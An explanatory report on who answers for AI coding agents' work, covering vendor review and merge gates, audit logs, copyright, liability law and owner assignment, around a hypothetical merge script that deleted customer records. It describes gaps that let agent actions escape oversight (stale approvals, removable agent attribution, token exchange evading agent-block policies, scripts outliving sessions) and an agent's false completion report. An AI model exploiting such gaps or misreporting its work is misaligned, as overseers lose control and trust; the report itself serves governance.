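GitHub, like Cursor, now lets its AI reviewer approve pull requests. According to *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026), these approvals can count towards the number a repository requires. The feature is off by default, and administrators can limit it to certain files. New commits cancel the approval, as they would a human reviewer's. A few days earlier, GitHub (2026) had extended the reviewer's automatic reviews to pull requests opened by bots, including its own Copilot agent. The announcement about approvals makes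 no exception for code that Copilot wrote. GitHub's August documentation barred the agent from approving its own pull requests, but it's unclear whether that rule also stops one Copilot product from approving another's work.

### GitHub's different terms for individuals and companies

GitHub's terms for individuals require the user to review, test and validate AI output before using it. Farrag and Saber searched three documents for volume-licence customers, such as large companies, for 21 terms related to checking output and found no similar duty.

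Anthropic and Sourcegraph, another coding-tool vendor, don't fit one possible explanation, that consumer contracts spell out duties while business contracts leave more to general law. Anthropic tells customers to check output in both its consumer and commercial contracts, and each contract contains six of the 21 terms. Sourcegraph's 647-word AI supplement for business customers makes them "solely responsible for reviewing and validating any Outputs before use". GitHub's comparable supplement contains none of the 21 terms, though it is longer, at 951 words.

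The missing duty to check may be in another document. GitHub's supplement refers customers to Microsoft's product terms, which Farrag and Saber did not retrieve. Even if no contract mentions this duty, general law may impose it, and the omission wouldn't by itself make GitHub liable for the retailer's deleted records.

GitHub's terms also fit its agent badly. Its documentation describes an agent that writes commits and opens pull requests, but the AI section of its terms for individuals refers only to inputs and outputs and never uses the words "agent" or "autonomous". The closest provision on acting through software covers machine accounts, which a person sets up for automated use, and makes the account's owner ultimately responsible for what the machine does. Business customers also have difficulty finding the right document. One current GitHub document sends Copilot customers to product-specific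 terms that GitHub withdrew on 5 March 2026.

### Whether a check blocks the work, and who performs it

Farrag and Saber ask two separate questions about each check on an AI agent, whether the product blocks further progress until the check has happened and whether a person performs it. They began with a single scale of the kind often used in guidance on overseeing AI, which runs from enforced to merely advised to absent. They could not place Cursor's approving agent on that scale because its check is enforced but no person performs it.

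| | A person performs it | Software performs it |
|---|---|---|
| **Work stops until the check happens** | Devin asks a person to approve each deployment through its hosting feature | Cursor's agent approves pull requests below a set risk level |
| **Work can continue without it** | GitHub advises reviewers to check a pull request thoroughly before merging | Cursor's Bugbot reviews every pull request and flags problems |

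The statement "every pull request is reviewed" could describe any of these four arrangements. Vendors describe binding controls and nonbinding advice in much the same tone.

Even a binding control may not be switched on. Farrag and Saber list 18 mechanisms, of which 15 stop the work. According to the vendors, customers can turn 13 of those 15 on or off, or get permission to bypass them. For nine of the 15, the vendors don't state the default clearly, and Farrag and Saber infer that they are off by default. Required approvals on GitHub are among the nine. If the retailer had never turned them on, the developer could have merged the agent's script without a colleague's approval.

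An approval can also be out of date by the time the code is merged. GitHub lets a team set a pull request to merge automatically once it has the required approvals and has passed its tests. GitHub cancels the automatic merge if someone without write access then adds code, but not if someone with write access or an agent working on the branch does. A company can prevent this by cancelling approvals whenever the code changes, or by requiring approval from someone other than the person who made the latest change. Farrag and Saber infer that both settings are off by default.

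### Merge gates and names on commits

The four tools differ in what they require before a merge and in whose name they put on the work.

| Tool | What stands between the agent's work and the merge | Whose name goes on the commit |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | The agent cannot approve or merge its own pull request | The agent as author, with the person who assigned the task as co-author |
| Devin | Cognition recommends human review but does not require it | The Devin bot |
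| Cursor | An agent can approve changes below a risk level the company sets | Not documented, though a badge shows that the commit came from Cursor |
| Claude Code | Anthropic advises review, and one mode blocks merges that no person has approved | Claude as a co-author, unless the user turns this off |

GitHub's rule is the strictest of the four, but it has a partial exception. In the Copilot app, a user can tell a Copilot session to fix whatever is blocking a pull request and merge it as soon as GitHub's rules allow. A person still decides to merge, but may decide before the final version of the code is written.

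Claude Code blocks the agent from merging a pull request that no human has approved, but only in auto mode, where a second model reviews the agent's actions in place of the user. The merge stays blocked until a person retries it by hand. Individual and team subscribers normally start in auto mode, but sessions on enterprise accounts don't, so enterprise customers may have to turn it on themselves. Anthropic also warns that when the tool condenses a long session to save space, it can lose limits the user has stated.

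These differences in naming affect anyone who later searches the code's history for agents' work. If Claude Code had written the merge script under its default settings, a line at the end of the commit message would name the model as co-author, but changing three settings would remove every sign of an agent. In the documentation Farrag and Saber collected, neither GitHub nor the Git project, which maintains the underlying version-control software, defines a standard label for agents' work.

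These labels don't change who is responsible under the contract. GitHub's terms for individual users make the user responsible for the output even when the agent is listed as its author.

### What an approval record leaves out

Farrag and Saber's main finding is that the records show an approval but not whether anyone carried out the check the terms require. GitHub's audit log, the company-wide list of who did what, doesn't distinguish a review that approves a change from one that only comments on it. A person who reads a change closely and merges it without submitting a review leaves no record of the reading.

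The log has a field that marks whether an agent performed an action, which should help distinguish Copilot's approvals from a colleague's, but it may not cover every case. A Cursor automation initially runs with the access rights of the person who set it up, and Farrag and Saber found no page confirming that GitHub would mark the automation's approvals as an agent's.

GitHub keeps these log entries for 180 days. The retailer's script deleted the records about half a year after the reviewer approved it, so the log entry could disappear just as the investigation begins. Farrag and Saber conclude that after seven months nobody could tell from the published record who endorsed a change and why. A pull request's page also shows submitted reviews, so their conclusion seems too strong about who endorsed the change. It is fair about why, unless the reviewer wrote down the reasons.

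As Farrag and Saber point out, the claim that no record shows the check is a claim that something is undocumented, and only three of the eight such claims in the study's register survived. This claim is still probably right for these four tools in August 2026, though a vendor could change that by adding one field. Two people read the relevant tool documentation in full, and the finding fits what earlier studies of human code review showed about approvals.

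A study of documents can't show what people do at these steps. Farrag and Saber found no dispute or investigation that failed because of a missing record, and they don't claim that the gap has harmed anyone. They predict that people leave the fewest traces of involvement at steps that the contracts don't address and where no record shows a check, and the most where a documented control forces someone to act. Others could test this by combining repositories' histories with their settings.

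## What the law says about title and liability

A contract binds only the parties who agree to it. The retailer and its vendor can decide between themselves who may use the merge script and who pays for its errors. But they can't create a copyright by agreeing that one exists, and the retailer's customers never accepted the vendor's terms. The retailer therefore has to look to the general law for title and for claims by outsiders. Courts have so far applied that law to very few cases about AI and hardly any about coding agents.

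### Copyright in code an agent wrote

In the United States, only a human can be the author of a copyrighted work. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler tried to register a picture that his system, the Creativity Machine, had produced on its own, and he named the machine as the author. The Copyright Office refused, and a federal appeals court, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the refusal in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* in March 2025. According to Sterne Kessler's *IP Hot Topic*, the judges noted that wherever the Copyright Act mentions machines, it describes them as tools that authors use. They added that a person can still hold copyright in a work made with AI assistance.

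The Supreme Court declined without comment to hear Thaler's appeal on 2 March 2026, as Bomboy (2026) reports in *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*. The refusal to register therefore stands, but the Supreme Court has not itself endorsed the human authorship rule. Morgan Lewis' *US Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted* (2026) notes that the Court could still consider the issue in a later case.

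A company would normally avoid Thaler's mistake by claiming that its developer was the author and the agent only a tool. The U.S. Copyright Office addressed that argument in a January 2025 report. Its *Copyright Office Releases Part 2 of Artificial Intelligence Report* (2025) explains that copyright protects AI output only where a human author determined enough of its expressive elements, and that merely providing prompts is not enough. HHR Art Law's *Copyright Office Issues Second Report on Generative AI* (2025) quotes the Office's reasoning that prompts mostly convey ideas, which copyright doesn't protect. The same prompt can also produce different outputs, so the user doesn't control how the system expresses the idea. The Office limited this conclusion to current technology, and a court could disagree with it.

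The developer's ticket asked for a script that merges duplicate customer records. The ticket supplied an idea, and the agent chose nearly all the code that expresses it, so the retailer probably holds no copyright in the script as a whole. A developer who spent a day rejecting drafts and dictating the program's structure would have a better claim. No US appeals court appears to have decided how much of this direction is enough for copyright.

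The rule that employers own what their employees write doesn't solve the retailer's problem, because it covers only work that has a human author. The D.C. Circuit rejected Thaler's attempt to apply it to work without one.

Without a human author, the script has no copyright, so a vendor's assignment of its rights "if any" may transfer nothing. The clause still stops the vendor from claiming the script later, but it does not help the retailer stop others from copying it.

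### What a company can still protect

If the developer had rewritten the comparison of match keys by hand, the retailer could claim copyright in that part, provided it was original enough. The agent also edited a shared function that the retailer's engineers had written years earlier, and the engineers' original code keeps its protection. Proving who wrote what is difficult. Since March 2023, the Copyright Office has asked applicants to disclose AI-generated material that is more than trivial, and owners of US works generally have to apply for registration before they can sue. A commit that lists Copilot as author and the developer as co-author would weaken a company's claim that the developer wrote everything, although the label doesn't settle who legally counts as the author.

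Trade-secret law is often more useful for internal code because it doesn't require a human author. In the US, it protects information that has economic value because others don't know it, as long as the company takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. The merge script could qualify if it gave the retailer an advantage over competitors. But a competitor may lawfully give the same task to the same agent and get a very similar script. The protection also ends if the retailer publishes the code.

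Contracts can fill some of the gap. The retailer can forbid employees and contractors from taking code with them, and a software company can restrict what its customers do with a program. But these contracts don't bind a stranger who finds the code online. This matters little to the retailer, since hardly anyone would want its merge script, but a company that sells software might be unable to stop others from copying large parts of its product.

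In the United Kingdom, the same script might have an owner. Section 9(3) of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 covers computer-generated works that have no human author. It treats the person who made the arrangements necessary for the work as its author, and protection lasts 50 years. That person could be the developer or the vendor. In *Nova Productions v Mazooma Games* (2006), a case about a video game of pool, the High Court held that the programmer who devised the game, not the player, had made the arrangements for the images on the screen. If a court reasoned the same way about agents, the vendor would have had a right to assign, and the words "if any" would matter much less. The rule may not last, because the government raised the possibility of abolishing it in a consultation that opened in December 2024.

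### Moffatt v. Air Canada

A company that doesn't hold copyright in its AI's output can still face claims from outsiders over it. The best-known ruling on a company's responsibility for what its AI tells a customer is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, a small-claims body.

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on 11 November 2022, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website that day to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The airline's chatbot said that customers who had already travelled could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Its answer linked to a page with the rule that the airline accepted no such requests after travel. An employee said by telephone that the reduced fare would be about C$380 each way, but there was no evidence that the employee mentioned the deadline. Moffatt bought a ticket to Toronto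 and, a few days later, a ticket back.

Moffatt applied for the reduced fare on 17 November and exchanged emails with the airline for months. In February 2023 an employee admitted the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem, but the airline still refused the refund. Moffatt then brought a claim without a lawyer.

Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, wrote that the airline was in effect suggesting that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions, and he called this "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, for which the airline was responsible. The phrase "a separate legal entity" is Rivers's, though it is often attributed to Air Canada.

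Moffatt won on negligent misrepresentation. This claim requires a duty of care, an untrue or misleading statement, carelessness in making it, reasonable reliance on it and a resulting loss. Rivers found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. He also saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the website against another. He awarded C$650.88 in damages, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in fees, a total of C$812.02. (The two fares he lists add up to C$1,640.36, but he used C$1,630.36, so Moffatt seems to have lost ten dollars to an arithmetic error.)

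The ruling doesn't bind other courts, and Air Canada defended itself poorly. It gave no information about how the chatbot worked and relied on contract terms that it never produced. The tribunal therefore didn't decide whether a clear disclaimer or evidence of careful testing would have protected the airline.

The decision is a good guide to agents that answer customers, but it applies less directly to the merge script, which made no statement to anyone outside the retailer. It would be more relevant if the retailer had forwarded the agent's completion report to the partner firm as assurance that its systems were ready for the file. A court could then treat the report as the retailer's own statement and ask whether anyone had taken reasonable care to check it.

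### California's AB 316

A California statute has since ruled out the most extreme version of the separate-entity argument. Governor Newsom signed AB 316 in October 2025 (Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm*, 2025), and it took effect on 1 January 2026. California's *Civil Code section 1714.46* bars a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm".

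The ban is narrower than it may sound. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), there were no examples of defendants using such a defence successfully, and plaintiffs would still have to prove every element of their claims. TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, feared that courts would stop defendants from presenting any evidence about the AI. The final law addresses this objection by allowing evidence about causation, whether the harm was foreseeable, and the fault of others.

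If customers sued in California over the deleted records, the retailer could not argue in its defense that the agent acted on its own. It could argue that the vendor was partly at fault, and the vendor could reply that the retailer let the script run without a limit on deletions. The retailer could also argue that nobody could have foreseen the blank keys, although an engineer who knew about the import program might well have foreseen them. Courts have not yet decided when a permitted argument about foreseeability becomes the forbidden argument that the agent acted on its own.

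The script probably isn't AI under AB 316, because it follows fixed rules, but the agent that wrote it is. The time between the agent's work and the harm shouldn't matter if a plaintiff can show that the work caused the harm. Even if the statute didn't apply, the retailer would face an ordinary negligence claim over its software.

### The EU rules on defective products

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) requires an injured person to prove only that a product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. They do not have to show that somebody was careless, as they would in a negligence case. A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect. The directive covers products that companies sell or first use commercially after 8 December 2026.

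Under EU product liability law, software counts as a product, including AI systems and software that runs in the cloud. The recitals, the explanatory passages before the articles, exclude information and "the mere source code of software". A false completion report is information, so it is probably not a defective product itself, though a claimant could argue that the agent that wrote it is defective.

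The injured person can sue the manufacturer of the product and, in many cases, the manufacturer of a defective component. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the importer and the manufacturer's authorised representative are also liable. If there is no importer or authorised representative, the company that stores and ships the product is also liable. A company that substantially modifies a product and puts it back on the market counts as its manufacturer. Distributors, and in some circumstances online platforms, become liable if they can't identify a responsible company or their own supplier within a month.

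Someone who develops a product for their own use can also count as its manufacturer. An EU retailer that first ran the merge script after 8 December could therefore be the script's manufacturer, even though it never sold it.

The retailer would still probably owe nothing under the directive for the 2,999 records. Only natural persons can claim, and the directive covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of data, but not data used for professional purposes. Purely financial losses don't qualify by themselves. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) describes the data exclusion too narrowly, as applying only to data used exclusively for work, when the recitals also exclude data used partly for work.

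The result would be different if the retailer had a pharmacy counter, the script deleted a customer's allergy record, and the customer then received a harmful medicine. The customer could sue for personal injury without proving that anyone had been careless. A claim against the agent's vendor would be harder because the customer would need to show that the agent itself was defective, and it is uncertain whether one bad script would be enough.

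The directive also prevents companies from limiting this liability by contract. If a private user's coding agent deleted family photographs, a $100 contractual cap on the vendor's liability would not apply to a valid claim under the directive. But the user would receive no compensation for the lost files if a free backup existed.

Access to evidence may matter as much as the definition of a product. Once a claim looks plausible, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, and it presumes the product was defective if the defendant fails to comply. Germany has gone further and lets courts order disclosure from third parties, including software providers, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026). A German court might therefore order an agent's vendor to hand over a session record in a case against the vendor's customer.

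These rights depend on national laws, and many countries are late. In the summer of 2026, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) counted three states that had finished writing the directive into national law (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with drafts, seven that had taken initial steps and five with no known progress. Germany published its act on 27 October, bringing the total to at least four of the 27 member states. As of early November, Eversheds Sutherland found no significant progress in 13 states, including France and Spain. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025) notes that the directive doesn't apply directly. An injured person in a state that misses the deadline may therefore have to rely on the old national law until the new one passes.

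The directive leaves other claims open. Under the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, accidentally destroying personal data can be a breach, and people can claim compensation for damage an infringement causes them. The retailer's customers would probably do better with a GDPR claim than with a defective-product claim. Britain may also extend its product liability rules to software. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026) reports that the Law Commission opened a consultation on this on 8 October and expects to publish its final report in late 2027.

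### Laws that require a responsible person

Liability law makes a company pay for harm but usually doesn't require it to choose an owner in advance. The EU's AI Act comes closer to requiring this for high-risk systems. Article 14 requires makers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Article 26(2) requires organisations that use them to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

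These duties do not apply yet. Mondaq's *Italy's Evolving AI Framework* reports that an EU regulation in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for standalone high-risk systems, such as software used in hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices.

Whether an AI system is high-risk depends mainly on its purpose, and the list of high-risk uses includes some in employment, education, critical infrastructure and law enforcement. A coding agent isn't high-risk merely because it can edit files and run commands, and Farrag and Saber found nothing in the list that covers coding agents as such. An agent could be high-risk if a company used it to rank job applicants. If the agent instead wrote the code for an applicant-ranking system, that system could be high-risk even though the agent was not. Merging a retailer's duplicate customer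 records is very different from both cases.

Even where Article 26(2) applies and the company must give the overseer authority, that person is not quite the accountable owner described earlier, because the article doesn't make them personally liable when something goes wrong.

British financial regulation does make senior managers personally accountable. Under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which began with banks in 2016, regulators approve the people in senior roles, and each has a written statement of responsibilities. If a firm breaks the rules in an area that a senior manager runs, regulators can act against that manager, but they must show that the manager did not take reasonable steps to prevent the breach. In July 2025, the Treasury and the regulators proposed simplifying the regime while still requiring named senior managers.

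A case from before coding agents shows how this could work. In 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, and many could not use their accounts properly for weeks. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority, one of the two main financial regulators, fined the bank's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620. It found that he had not taken reasonable steps to make sure TSB obtained enough assurance from its supplier about the supplier's readiness to run the system. A senior manager who accepted an agent's report of readiness without checking it might face similar questions. The regulators don't appear to have brought such a case over an AI agent.

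### The company's liability and the employee's exposure

If the retailer were a bank, it would have a list of names to start from when it looked for an owner the next morning. As an ordinary retailer, it must decide internally what happens to the people involved, and that decision is separate from any claim by its customers.

Outsiders will normally sue the company, because an employer is usually liable for its employees' carelessness in the course of their work and has more money than they do. A careless employee can sometimes be personally liable too, but customers with a small financial loss have little reason to look for the employee who approved the merge script.

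Whether the retailer can pass the cost on to that colleague depends on employment law. In California, section 2802 of the Labor Code generally requires employers to cover necessary losses that employees incur directly through their work. German labour courts reduce an employee's share according to the degree of fault, and one who was only slightly careless pays nothing. Both rules still allow some forms of discipline, and employers in California can fire most employees without proving that they did anything wrong. A reviewer in a moral crumple zone is therefore more likely to lose a job or a reputation than to pay the customers.

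Seemann fears that developers could go to prison over code written by language models, but his Volkswagen example is weak support for this. The engineer in that case pleaded guilty to conspiring to deceive regulators and customers about emissions, which is very different from approving a script too quickly.

Italy's new rules are closer to what Seemann fears. According to Mondaq, it has been a crime there since 30 September 2026 to omit mandatory safeguards or human oversight for a high-risk AI system if the omission endangers life or safety. That offence would not cover the merge script, because the agent wasn't a high-risk system and the deletion endangered nobody.

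The departed developer probably faces even less risk than the reviewer. The retailer can no longer discipline the developer, and suing would be worthwhile only in unusual circumstances, such as deliberate sabotage. Courts have not settled whether approving an agent's change without reading it is ordinary carelessness or something worse. In places where an employee's share of the loss depends on the degree of fault, this could determine how much the reviewer pays.

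## How companies assign a human owner to an agent

No law in force would clearly have required the retailer to name an owner for the merge script, so naming one would have been voluntary. Governments and software companies have published advice on how to assign an owner. Much of it treats an agent rather like a new employee, with an account, limited access to the company's systems and somebody to report to.

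One of the more detailed official versions is the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) from IMDA, Singapore's communications and media regulator. IMDA published version 1.5 on 20 May, after more than 60 companies had commented on the first version, and updated it on 5 June. The framework is guidance, so a company can ignore it without penalty.

### From an inventory to a named person

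A company starts with a central inventory of its agents and what each may access. IMDA recommends issuing every agent's identity from one system, so that the company can spot odd behaviour and remove agents it no longer needs. The inventory is complete only if somebody registers each agent. If developers at the retailer can start agents on their laptops without telling anyone, it will omit the agents that most need monitoring.

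Each agent then gets its own identity, which works like an employee's account. IMDA wants this identity to be cryptographically verifiable, so other systems can confirm that a request comes from that agent. The company should also record whether the agent was acting independently or for a particular user.

Next, the company links the agent's identity to whoever will answer for it. IMDA would accept "a supervising agent, a human user, or an organisational department". This is looser than requiring an accountable human owner, because a department is not a person and a supervising agent needs an owner too. IMDA insists elsewhere that organisations and the people who oversee agents remain accountable, but the retailer could follow the identity advice exactly without naming a person responsible for the agent.

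The company also limits what the agent may read, change and spend. IMDA prefers limits enforced by software over instructions in a prompt, which an agent may not follow. It adds that people shouldn't be able to give an agent more access than they have themselves.

Terminal 3, a data-privacy company in Hong Kong, describes in the framework how it limits the agent that runs its payroll. Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues a digital credential that lists the employee records the agent may use and caps the total bank transfer at base salaries plus a margin. If salaries came to $500,000 and the margin were 5%, the system would block any transfer above $525,000, however the agent had arrived at the figure. (The companies in the framework's case studies describe their own systems, so the cases show how a control is meant to work but are weak evidence that it does.)

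Besides these limits, the company needs a log that ties each action to the agent's identity and a rule, which the retailer didn't have, for what happens when the owner leaves.

Technical standards for agents' identities are at an early stage. IMDA notes that existing systems usually grant fixed permissions to one user at a time, so they are poorly suited to an agent that works for several people or starts other agents. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has no standard for companies to follow yet, but in February it published a draft concept paper on the problem, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents* describes the draft as a proposal for a project to adapt existing identity systems to agents,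 with questions for industry and government. The draft drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the notice for a talk on NIST's next steps scheduled for 10 November.

### Agents that use an employee's account

The quickest way to get an agent working is to let it use the account of the employee who started it. The agent can then do whatever that employee can do. If the retailer's developer could read payroll files, an agent merging customer records through the developer's account could read them too.

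The log also becomes misleading, because it shows the developer's name whether the developer or the agent deleted a record. Blocking the account to stop the agent locks the developer out too.

Formal delegation is tidier but has its own risk. In Microsoft's system, an agent can exchange a user's token (a temporary digital pass) for a new one that covers only the system the agent needs to reach. The user is still the subject of the new token. Entra Diff's *Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, a list of AI-generated summaries of changes to Microsoft's documentation, notes that access policies aimed at agent identities don't apply to requests made this way. An administrator who blocked all agent identities could therefore believe every agent had stopped while some were still working on behalf of users.

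If the merge script had run on the developer's account rather than its own, it would probably have stopped in the spring, when the retailer closed the developer's account, and the 2,999 customers would still be in the database. This isn't a reliable safeguard, since a payroll script would stop just as suddenly, and companies sometimes keep old accounts open to avoid that. But an agent with its own identity keeps running after an employee's account is closed, so the company has to set an end date for it.

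### Owners and sponsors in Microsoft Entra Agent ID

Many companies manage employees' accounts with Microsoft Entra, and its Agent ID product extends the system to agents. In Agent ID, an owner is a technical administrator who can change the agent's settings and credentials. A sponsor is a business representative who answers for the agent's purpose and decides whether the company still needs the agent and what access to request for it.

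Entra requires every new agent identity to have a sponsor, but owners are optional, and an owner can be another piece of software. Someone who looks up an agent's owner could therefore find nobody, or a program, while the person accountable for the agent is listed as its sponsor.

The sponsor listed for an agent may never have agreed to the role. If a user creates an agent through an application and names no sponsor, Entra makes that user the sponsor. Some groups can also be sponsors, which gives every member a sponsor's rights. If a group has 40 members, any of them can stop the agent in an emergency, but each could reasonably assume that another member is watching it.

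Sponsors can disable an agent or soft-delete it (a deletion that can be undone). Microsoft's documentation used to say that they could also re-enable an agent, but Microsoft removed that statement in early September, as shown by the comparison of the old and new wording in Entra Diff's *Agent Owners Sponsors Managers* (2026). A sponsor who disables an agent by mistake now has to ask an owner or administrator to re-enable it.

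This arrangement is mostly sensible. A sales director who sees customer records disappearing can stop the agent without understanding its code, and a technical person has to look at it before it runs again. But sponsors may hesitate to stop an agent they can't restart themselves, especially if it has no owner and they don't know which administrator to call.

Entra also lets administrators disable all the agents made from one template, or block every agent in the company. Microsoft warns that the company-wide block can make existing agents fail and lead teams to use identities that are harder to monitor. If a company's only option is to block every agent, it will probably wait too long to do it.

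### What each person can decide

In IMDA's framework, PwC Singapore describes a similar division of work for agents that draft sections of internal reports. A "use case owner" confirms that the business needs the system and makes sure people oversee it. An internal engineering team builds and maintains it, a separate risk team gives advice, and specialists check each draft before anyone relies on it.

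| Person | Can decide | Needs someone else to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Business owner (Entra's sponsor) | Whether the company still needs the agent, and whether to stop it | How the agent works, and whether it is safe to restart |
| Technical owner (Entra's owner) | Settings and credentials, and how to repair or restart the agent | Whether the benefit to the business justifies the risk |
| Reviewer of one output | Whether to accept this script, report or decision | What the agent may access, and how much work arrives for review |

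At the retailer, the business owner would have been someone like the head of customer data, who could judge whether wrongly deleting a record was worse than keeping a duplicate. An engineer could have turned that judgement into a limit on deletions. The colleague who approved the script could only accept or reject the diff.

Some roles give a person little power over the agent. Entra lets a company record a manager for an agent's user account. The manager can request access for the agent but can't change or delete it, and can't stop it unless they are also a sponsor, an owner or an administrator. If the company blamed them for a failure, they would be a moral crumple zone, a person who takes the blame for something they had little control over.

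An owner also needs time. If a sponsor has 30 agents and needs 20 minutes a week to review each one's work, that takes ten hours a week on top of the sponsor's ordinary job. A company that records an owner for each agent and changes nothing else has decided whom to blame if something goes wrong, but the agents get no more attention than before. This is why Article 26 of the EU's AI Act requires the person assigned to have competence, training and authority.

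IMDA suggests checking whether oversight works by tracking how often people reject or change an agent's proposals and how long they take to respond. A low rejection rate could mean that the proposals are good or that reviewers aren't checking them. Response times are less ambiguous, because someone who approves a 400-line change in 20 seconds hasn't read it properly.

Sorting work by risk can leave people with fewer decisions and more time for each. Dayos, a Singapore company that sells automation software, told IMDA that its agent resolves about 60% of internal IT requests without an engineer, and a reviewer regularly audits a sample of these. Another 30% need an engineer's approval. The agent isn't allowed to handle the remaining 10%, which include live deployments and security changes. The sorting needs care, however. Dayos treats access requests as fully reversible, but withdrawing access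 doesn't retrieve files that someone has already copied.

IMDA also advises companies to refuse an action by default when the person who should approve it can't be reached. That would help if an owner had left and the agent kept sending requests to a mailbox nobody reads. But it would not have stopped the merge script, which never requested approval.

### When the owner leaves

On one page of its guidance, Microsoft says that when a sponsor leaves the organisation, Entra automatically makes the sponsor's manager the new sponsor. On another, Microsoft lists this transfer among the tasks an administrator can choose to include in a workflow for departing employees. It is unclear whether the transfer always happens without that workflow, so a company should test it with a dummy account before relying on it.

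Even if the transfer works, the new sponsor may not know about it. Microsoft's *Configure Lifecycle Workflows for Sponsor Mover/Leaver Scenarios* warns that when agents pass to the manager, "no human actively knows they are now responsible" unless the company has set up notifications. The agent keeps its old permissions. An auditor would find a valid name in the sponsor field, even though that person might never have heard of the agent.

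Microsoft presents the workflows as the remedy and says they ensure "human acknowledgment" of each change. But the only sponsor tasks it lists are emailing the manager and any co-sponsors and transferring the sponsorship, and none of these, as described, requires a reply. An email is much better than no notice, but a manager who inherits 12 agents from a departing employee may well ignore it.

A stricter rule would complete the handover only when a successor accepted the role. Before the last day, the departing owner would explain to the successor what the agent does and what could go wrong. The successor would try stopping the agent and then accept in writing. If nobody accepted by a fixed date, the company would switch the agent off. Entra offers parts of this in preview. Its lifecycle policies can require periodic reconfirmation and a minimum number of sponsors, and can trigger action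 against agents that fail these requirements after a grace period.

People also change jobs within a company, and this can be harder to notice than a departure. The old sponsor still has a working account and answers emails, but may no longer know what the agent is for.

### Scripts that outlive the agent's session

Most of these controls would not have covered the merge script. Entra Agent ID manages the identities of agents, but the script was ordinary code that kept running after the agent had finished. If the script ran under its own account, the retailer could have deleted the agent and the script would still have run that night.

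Inactivity rules don't detect such scripts either. A Microsoft preview policy notifies owners when an agent identity has been inactive for 60 days, disables the identity after 90 and deletes it after 455, according to Entra Diff's summary. If the script signed in under the agent's identity every night, the identity would presumably count as active. If the script used another account, the policy would disable the agent's identity but leave the script running.

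The simplest remedy is to add scheduled scripts to the agent inventory when the scripts go live. The entry for the merge script could have been short: the script merges duplicate customers every night, it can delete customer records, the data team maintains it, the head of customer data owns it, and anyone on the data team can turn it off in the job scheduler. The entry should also have included a review date. Throwaway scripts don't need entries if people delete them after use, and an inventory that includes hundreds of them will soon be out of date.

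The team that runs the affected system is usually the best choice to maintain a script, because it hears about changes such as a new import file. That team should have a chance to refuse. At the retailer, the data team inherited the merge script in a reorganisation, and nobody asked whether the team understood the code.

To retire scripts, a company could apply IMDA's advice that an agent's permissions should expire after a set time or at the end of a session. Suppose the merge script went live in January with permission to delete records for 90 days. The permission would have expired in April, about when the developer left, and somebody would have had to decide whether to renew it. That person might have renewed it without checking the script, but the retailer would at least have known whom to ask in the summer.

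Expiry will sometimes stop a useful script because somebody missed a reminder. It is still worthwhile for a script that deletes records, since a few weeks of duplicates do little harm. A script that makes backups should instead keep running and send reminders that get harder to ignore.

### The Linux kernel's rule

Assigning a human owner is harder for open-source projects, because they accept code from people they don't employ. The Linux kernel project already required contributors to add a "Signed-off-by" line to each change, certifying that they have the right to submit the code under the project's licence. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants*, AI agents must not add this line, because only people can legally certify this. The human submitter must review all the AI-generated code, check that it complies with the licence, sign off personally and take "full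 responsibility for the contribution".

The agent gets a separate "Assisted-by" line naming the tool and the model version. This separates the two roles more clearly than Copilot's author and co-author labels do. However, another copy of the Linux kernel documentation gives a format that begins with "LLM", so someone looking through the history for AI-assisted changes may have to search for both formats.

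This strict view, that whoever submits the code answers for all of it, suits the kernel better than it would suit many companies. Kernel contributors can usually hold back a change until they understand it, while an employee with a deadline has less freedom to wait. A separate maintainer also decides whether to accept each kernel change.

The sign-off also records only who was responsible at the time of submission. Because contributors leave, the kernel keeps a file called MAINTAINERS that lists who looks after each part of the code and marks parts with no current maintainer as orphaned. The developer's merge of the script was equivalent to a sign-off, but the retailer had no file like MAINTAINERS, which would have listed the script as orphaned before the summer.

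### How often owners exist, and whether they help

There is little good evidence on how many agents have an owner. Asana, which sells work-management software, surveyed 2,025 knowledge workers in 2025 and found that a third did not know whom to contact about an AI problem. The sample is fairly large, but the question covers AI in general and measures what workers know rather than whether agents have owners. A company could have a complete register of owners that a third of its staff have never seen, or no register but a colleague everyone knows to contact.

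Surveys by identity software vendors deserve more caution, because the vendors benefit if agents without owners seem common and alarming. The answers also depend on what counts as an owner. For example, a company that uses Entra could truthfully report that every new agent had a sponsor when it was created, even if half the sponsors got the role automatically and have forgotten about it.

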